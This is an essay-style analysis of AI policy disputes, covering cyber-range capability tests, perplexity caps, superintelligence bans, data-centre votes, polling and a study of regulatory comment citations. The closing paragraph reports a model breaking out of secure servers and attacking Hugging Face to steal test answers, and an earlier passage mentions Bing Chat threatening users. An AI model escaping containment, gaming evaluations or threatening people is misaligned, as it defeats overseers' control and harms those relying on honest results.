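Among current AI disputes, the one over what models can do in a cyberattack is one of the closest to tornado politics. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI staff built this one without deliberately planting a way in. The two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.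 In April, the best result on an easier range came from Claude Mythos Preview, which finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

The December result supports only limited conclusions because the models ran without their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But each limitation suggests another test, and people on both sides could say in advance what result would change their minds. Other evaluators can also check the trend. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

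Tests of this kind can establish what a model can do, but not who should have access to it. Wider access might help defenders find their own weaknesses and also help attackers exploit them. People could accept all the test results and still disagree about which effect matters more.

A second dispute is about how to measure a limit on AI capabilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a given score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The trend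 in his figures drew attention. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic. He shares the aim and published his company's figures, but argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks. There is already evidence for the first point. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same score from the first stage of training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Similarly, in *OpenAI Shares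 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example of gaming the limit, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. They also warn that companies could keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance suddenly when it was lifted. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger scheme.

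Pachocki lists progress outside the first stage of training as a weakness of his measure, so his view is close to Kaplan's. Their disagreement is mostly technical, and experiments could narrow it. It looks like tornado politics partly because the people in it already want a limit of some kind. Evidence would help less in deciding where to set the limit. Altman says limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). How much confidence is enough depends on a person's break-even risk, which perplexity scores can't determine.

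### The superintelligence ban and the data centre votes

The dispute over banning superintelligence is further from tornado politics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. These demands roughly match Pielke's two conditions. The public could still refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, so scientists alone would not settle the matter.

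In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that AI companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many innovations away. If he is right, we would lose very little from a ban on superintelligence alone, but a ban on precursors could still take away useful systems. His confidence became harder to share after he wrote, when Anthropic's AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November.

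Evidence could settle whether Newport is right, perhaps quite soon, but not what to do if he is wrong, because people with break-even risks of 25% and 0.1% would still vote differently at most plausible values of p. They would also disagree about which policy should apply while the evidence is unclear, and whoever chooses that starting policy decides what happens for as long as the experts disagree. The 2025 statement would forbid development until scientists agree that it is safe, whereas Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" within limits.

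Local opponents of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, give reasons that include electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). These disputes have little to do with extinction. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

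Engineers can estimate all three, and a good estimate might change some votes. But the people in Pielke's auditorium all face the same tornado, while a town with a data centre bears the local burdens of a service that people use everywhere. Residents could accept the company's figures and still decide that the project wasn't worth it to them. This conflict is over who benefits and who bears the burdens, so it is abortion politics in Pielke's terms. A company might still be able to end it by paying for the power supply or using less water, though no such offer would satisfy somebody who objects to AI itself.

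### How far Americans share values about AI

Polls suggest that AI does not yet divide Americans by party as abortion does. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

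This is less agreement than it seems. One person may say "too fast" for fear of extinction and another for fear of losing a job, and they may want different laws. A person with a break-even risk of 25% who puts p at 30% would give the same answer as someone with a break-even risk of 0.1% who puts p at 1%. If better safety research then cut both estimates by 80%, to 6% and 0.2%, only the first person would change their mind. A more useful poll would describe a benefit, such as a cure for most cancers, and ask what risk of catastrophe people would accept to get it.

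Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This broadly fits Jones's expectation that poorer people have more to gain from the gamble, although Asia includes some very rich countries, and people can be excited about AI without accepting a risk of extinction.

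### Acting without an agreed probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no theory to calculate from, as astronomers have for asteroids. That leaves personal judgment, which they consider too weak a basis for restricting people's freedom when reasonable people reject it. Somebody who wants a ban could answer that governments that let companies go ahead also act on a contested judgment, and impose the risk on everyone who thinks it too high.

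In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out expectations about AI that are partly testable. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Over the next few years, researchers can see whether that gap closes and whether businesses change as slowly as the three expect.

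Meanwhile they recommend resilience, meaning that societies should get better at withstanding harm from AI. Stronger defences against cyberattacks, for instance, make sense whether p is 0.12% or 20%, much as Pielke thought stricter building rules made sense whether or not greenhouse gases had strengthened hurricanes. People with very different break-even risks could support such defences. But someone who will accept only a 0.1% risk needs a reason to think the defences would bring the risk that low, and they might not do so against a superintelligence.

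Resilience can also conflict with a ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society more fragile, because defenders have fewer tools and a single failure can do more damage. Supporters of tight restrictions see wide access as the greater danger. Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. AISI's December tests can't answer it, because the simulated network had no defenders.

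## How experts and interest groups use evidence in AI policy

Evidence that could settle a dispute over AI still has to reach the people who decide, and much of it comes from groups that want a particular decision. In the United States, a federal agency planning a new rule generally has to publish the proposal, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources that people cited in such comments on AI and used Pielke's roles to interpret the results.

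One question was whether companies were using the comments for "information capture", which means gaining control over a regulator's decisions by submitting more technical material than anyone else can. AI companies seem well placed to do this because they know the most about their own systems.

### Who cites what

The University of Washington team chose 40 dockets from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments in total. Each docket consists of a proposed rule or a request for information, together with the comments on it. The team removed the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They also removed copies from mass campaigns, supplementary attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

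Commenters cite sources through hyperlinks, footnotes or reference lists. The team wrote a separate prompt for each style and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model extract every citation along with the sentence it supported. To check the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 90% of the citing sentences they had marked, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. For links and footnotes, both figures were close to 80%.

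They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites, mostly by fixed rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 looked up the sources the rules couldn't place. The team kept the confident answers, roughly half, and classified the rest itself. Sorting the commenters was less reliable. In a test, an AI tool picked the right industry code for 84 of 100 organisations, although a wrong code can still put an organisation in the right broad group.

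Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the team compared comments of equal length using a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are usually small but occasionally very large. They also allowed for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract unusually many citations. They estimated that a business comment of typical length contains 4.0 citations, and multiplied the other ratios by that number to get the last column of the table.

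| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups are not statistically significant. Universities cite about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cite roughly three times as many legal sources as businesses and twice as many government documents, so firms may be relying on the associations that represent them to cite sources. If so, looking at businesses alone understates how much industry cites.

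Commenters of every kind cited their own work. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations, an average of 55 each. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The team had expected businesses to stand out, because an earlier study found that the food industry cited its own evidence more than others did in public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. In their discussion, they still write that businesses refer to their own research most often, but in their data, universities' own work made up 40% of the research works universities cited, compared with 16% for businesses.

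Preprints, papers released before peer review, made up 42% of the citations to research. Commenters of all types cited them at similar rates once the team allowed for differences between individual organisations. By the time of the study, 44% of the cited preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

Tran and colleagues find little sign of information capture through public comments alone, but they note that AI companies can also influence policy through lobbying, testimony to Congress and the press. They also can't tell whether the citations affected regulators. They mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

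### Honest brokers or well-read advocates

The team sees civil society groups as honest brokers, because they cite all kinds of sources, and businesses as issue advocates, because they cite little and rely on their own standing and experience. It places universities and government bodies closer to science arbiters, because each mostly supplies the kind of evidence it produces.

This interpretation is less well supported than the counts behind it. Pielke's honest broker widens the range of policy options, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses. They measured how varied the evidence was instead. Suppose a campaign group wants a ban on facial recognition and cites court rulings, accuracy studies and news reports that all favour the ban. A company cites no evidence but describes three workable ways to write the rule. The team's measures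 would classify the campaign group as the honest broker, while Pielke's definition fits the company better. The team itself describes civil society groups as "drawing on whatever sources support their position", which is what an issue advocate does.

A business that explains how a rule would affect its own operations may have no outside source to cite, so a short reference list doesn't make it an advocate. The team did not examine how commenters used each citation, so it can't tell whether a commenter relied on a study or was trying to refute it.

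The paper also says that Pielke's roles are for decisions with high value conflict and high uncertainty, and it assumes that AI regulation is like that. Some of it surely is, but the 40 dockets cover different topics and questions. A well-referenced answer could be exactly what an agency needs when it asks which test best detects errors in a medical device, but references will help much less when the question is whether AI companies may train their models on artists' work without permission.

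The team removed many of the comments that might have revealed a conflict of values. One of them, reproduced as an example of a near-duplicate, is from someone who works in animation and complains that AI companies took people's work without consent or payment and now compete with them for clients. This is a complaint about fairness, and citing evidence would not make it stronger. Excluding such comments makes sense in a study of citations, but it leaves the part of the debate where people argue most like experts.

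A better test of Pielke's roles would be to read a sample of the comments and note how many policies each one describes, which it recommends, and whether it cites evidence against that recommendation. Most commenters would probably be advocates, which Pielke would accept as long as they were open about it. Regulators who read forty advocates with different aims may have a wide choice of policies, but they would have to assemble the options themselves, which is the honest broker's job.

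### The quarrel over "evidence-based" policy

Tran and colleagues think the low number of citations from businesses is hard to reconcile with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". They suspect that these calls are a way to delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the fullest case for that suspicion in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. One of their examples is Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Newsom objected that the bill addressed risks that nobody had yet observed.

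Casper and his co-authors, who do not oppose the use of evidence, argue that the existing evidence is biased, so governments that wait for evidence before acting will neglect some risks. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, fixed the problem after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also find it easier to measure a model's explicit prejudice than its subtler associations. And a good record can be misleading when failures are rare and severe, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

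They also argue from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper made a similar case against acting on climate change. Today's calls for evidence in AI policy use similar language, but such a demand can be reasonable in one dispute and not in another. The examples of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate leave out cases in which people demanded proof of a danger that turned out to be small.

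Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that ignorance may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce the missing information. They list 15 measures, including registering the most advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that without such rules, companies have a motive not to record dangers, because lawyers could use the records against them in court.

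Casper and colleagues most directly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, who wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues call its recommendations too vague to use, and report that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. In Pielke's terms, this is close to a charge of stealth issue advocacy. The article should have disclosed the ties, but they don't show that its argument is wrong, or even that its authors would have argued differently without them.

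One recommendation they call vague is to classify possible policies so that nobody misses an attractive one. Pielke would recognise this as work for an honest broker. Another is to draw up a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society. People could agree on such a blueprint before they knew which conditions would arise, but they would first have to settle their differences over values.

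The two camps have since moved closer, or were never very far apart. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate evidence as well as use it, and that when experts disagree, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster. Casper and his co-authors, who thank Bommasani for discussions, want nearly the same thing. The two camps still disagree about what governments should do in the meantime, which depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

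### Whether either side relies on the linear model

Casper and his co-authors reject the linear model's claim that agreement on the facts must come before political action. They end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that scientific proof had never been the proper basis for political action on social issues.

They come closer to accepting the model's other premise, that agreement on facts can compel political agreement. They answer the objection that paperwork rules will lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That leaves the decision to people rather than to the facts, but they expect information to influence it heavily. They also treat process rules as acceptable to everyone, whatever their view of the risks. When they discuss making developers register large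 systems, they call the danger of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the harms AI could do. Somebody who thinks those harms unlikely, or who distrusts the government more than the companies, could disagree. One of the 15 measures would also let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', which could burden a company far more than filling in a form.

Bommasani (2025) sets out his view most fully in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a paper he wrote alone. He divides the work of informing policy into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus, and says that no established institution forms consensus for AI. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to try this with a permanent working group, a special category of papers, and debates with surveys before and after. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call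 for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, about the article he wrote with colleagues, concedes that consensus will be difficult because AI researchers are divided.

This could easily become the linear model, but Bommasani mostly avoids it. He notes that governments have made important policies without consulting scientists, though he thinks they do better when they have evidence and consensus. He also separates questions that depend on expertise, such as which tests of a model to trust, from ideological ones, such as whether to regulate AI now, and proposes that NeurIPS work on the former. In the earlier article, Bommasani and colleagues observe that the European Union and the Trump administration seem to differ in "their fundamental values and objectives" but both need evidence. Pielke could agree, because good evidence would help each government pursue its own aims without bringing those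 aims closer together.

The separation is harder to maintain in his other example, thresholds. The Biden administration required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A lower threshold would cover more dangerous models but burden more developers of harmless ones. Scientists can study how well computing power predicts danger, but no experiment can determine how many needless reports are worth catching one dangerous model. NeurIPS could publish the likely errors at several thresholds and leave the choice to governments, but recommending a single number as the scientific consensus would make that choice for them.

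Bommasani also reports the criticism that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), his model for forming a consensus, can neglect extreme outcomes when it seeks agreement, because scientists agree more easily on expected ones. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus process may therefore help least with catastrophic risks, where people with different break-even risks most need an answer.

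### The two international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) is the latest in a series of scientific assessments that countries commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback, and Bengio states that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy.

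That mandate puts the assessment closest to a science arbiter, since its task is to synthesise evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and safety, not to compare policies as an honest broker would. The fit is imperfect because an arbiter answers decision makers' questions, whereas Bengio's experts had full discretion over the content. According to Bommasani, the series does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed and relies on the authors' judgment of quality. This is understandable because so much AI research is in preprints, but readers have to trust the authors more as a result.

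The United Nations has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, inspired by the IPCC. Bommasani wrote in 2025 that the panel's exact function was still unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN that September might have jeopardized its role. Which of Pielke's roles the panel would play depends on how closely it follows the IPCC. The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. One of its three working groups assesses the physical science, as an arbiter would, and another assesses ways to limit climate change, which is closer to an honest broker's task. Governments review the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, but its scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. A UN panel on AI that covered only capabilities and risks would largely repeat Bengio's work, so the panel might be more useful if it compared possible policies.

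### Chairing and campaigning

Scientists who lead an assessment may also have public views on what governments should do. Bengio, for example, works at LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, as well as at the Université de Montréal. He was also the lead author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which Bommasani lists among papers on AI policy by groups of experts. Pielke does not object to scientists taking different roles at different times. But readers who know a chair's politics may suspect that the assessment is stealth issue advocacy, and opponents have a reason to encourage that suspicion.

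Besides the chair, the 2025 edition lists other authors with policy views, including Casper, Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree about how much evidence governments need before they restrict AI. A factual statement that all of them accept is more credible than one from a panel of scientists with no known opinions, because each of them would have had a motive to object to a statement slanted against their views. This protection against slant is weaker where they couldn't agree, because the chair and the lead writers may have more say over how to describe the disagreement.

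A chair could give up campaigning while in the post, but requiring this might exclude many of the people who know the subject best, and it would silence a scientist who had concluded that the danger was urgent. The IPCC requires its experts to declare conflicts of interest at the start, and an AI assessment could likewise require its authors to declare their policy positions. Readers could then check whether the findings followed the authors' politics, as Pielke thought they did in the dispute over the 2003 climate paper.

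This matters more in fields where a few scientists are prominent. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) reports that a small group of scientists accounts for a disproportionate share of the research that intergovernmental organisations cite. In AI governance, which has no single coordinating body, influence is more evenly spread but weaker. A stronger international panel would give scientists more influence and would probably concentrate it among fewer of them.

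### The comparison with climate politics

Oren Cass's *How to Worry About AI* (September 2026) argued that the debate over AI was repeating the one over climate change. In 2015 President Obama called climate change the greatest threat to future generations, and Pope Francis issued an encyclical about it. By 2026 there were similar warnings about AI, another papal encyclical and the same calls for global coordination. President Trump had dismissed predictions of AI doom as a "hoax", as he did predictions of climate doom. Cass thinks that neither risk is a hoax, but that the battle between "catastrophism and complacency" leaves too little room for pragmatism.

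Cass is a veteran of the climate dispute. In *Adding Economic Catastrophism to Climate Catastrophism Does Not Help*, he argued that the projected costs of climate change were manageable. He accepted the physical science of warming but rejected arguments that warming would lead to disaster. In the AI essay, he admits that his habits of mind may lead him to reject predictions of cataclysm on any subject, which would mislead him if one were correct.

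The natural counterpart in AI to Pielke's climate position is to accept the tests of what models can do but doubt that the models will lead to extinction. But the comparison is weaker where he relies on it most. Much of the damage from a warming climate builds up over decades, so people can adapt and correct some of their mistakes. They might not get that chance with an AI that escaped human control. Whether they would is one of the main disagreements between the two sides, and we can't learn the answer from the history of climate policy.

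Pielke's account of climate politics raises the worry that AI risk could become a scientized dispute. In a fully scientized dispute, most people would keep their policy preferences whatever the estimate of risk. The dispute over AI is only partly scientized so far. People who argue about the probability of catastrophe often do disagree about that probability, and a better estimate would change which policies some of them support.

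Party politics could push disputes over AI toward abortion politics. Tran and colleagues cite research on the science used by congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5% of the papers used were cited by both sides. If belief in AI doom became a mark of party loyalty, people would start to judge experts' estimates by which party those estimates helped. That hasn't happened yet. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* notes that Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, have both warned about losing control of our destiny to AI. Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, urges readers of The American Conservative not to let polarisation stop them from thinking carefully about AI.

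People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a disagreement about facts as one about values. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes the calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption. That may be true of some supporters. Others think the chance of extinction is one in five, and might welcome the disruption if they thought it was one in a thousand.

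An incident in July 2026 shows how tornado politics and abortion politics can arise at once. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's secure servers during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Some people called for tighter safeguards and others for a complete halt to AI development. Engineers can investigate how the model got out and whether better safeguards would have stopped it, and their findings might change some minds. But whether to halt development also depends on how much risk of a similar incident people are willing to accept.
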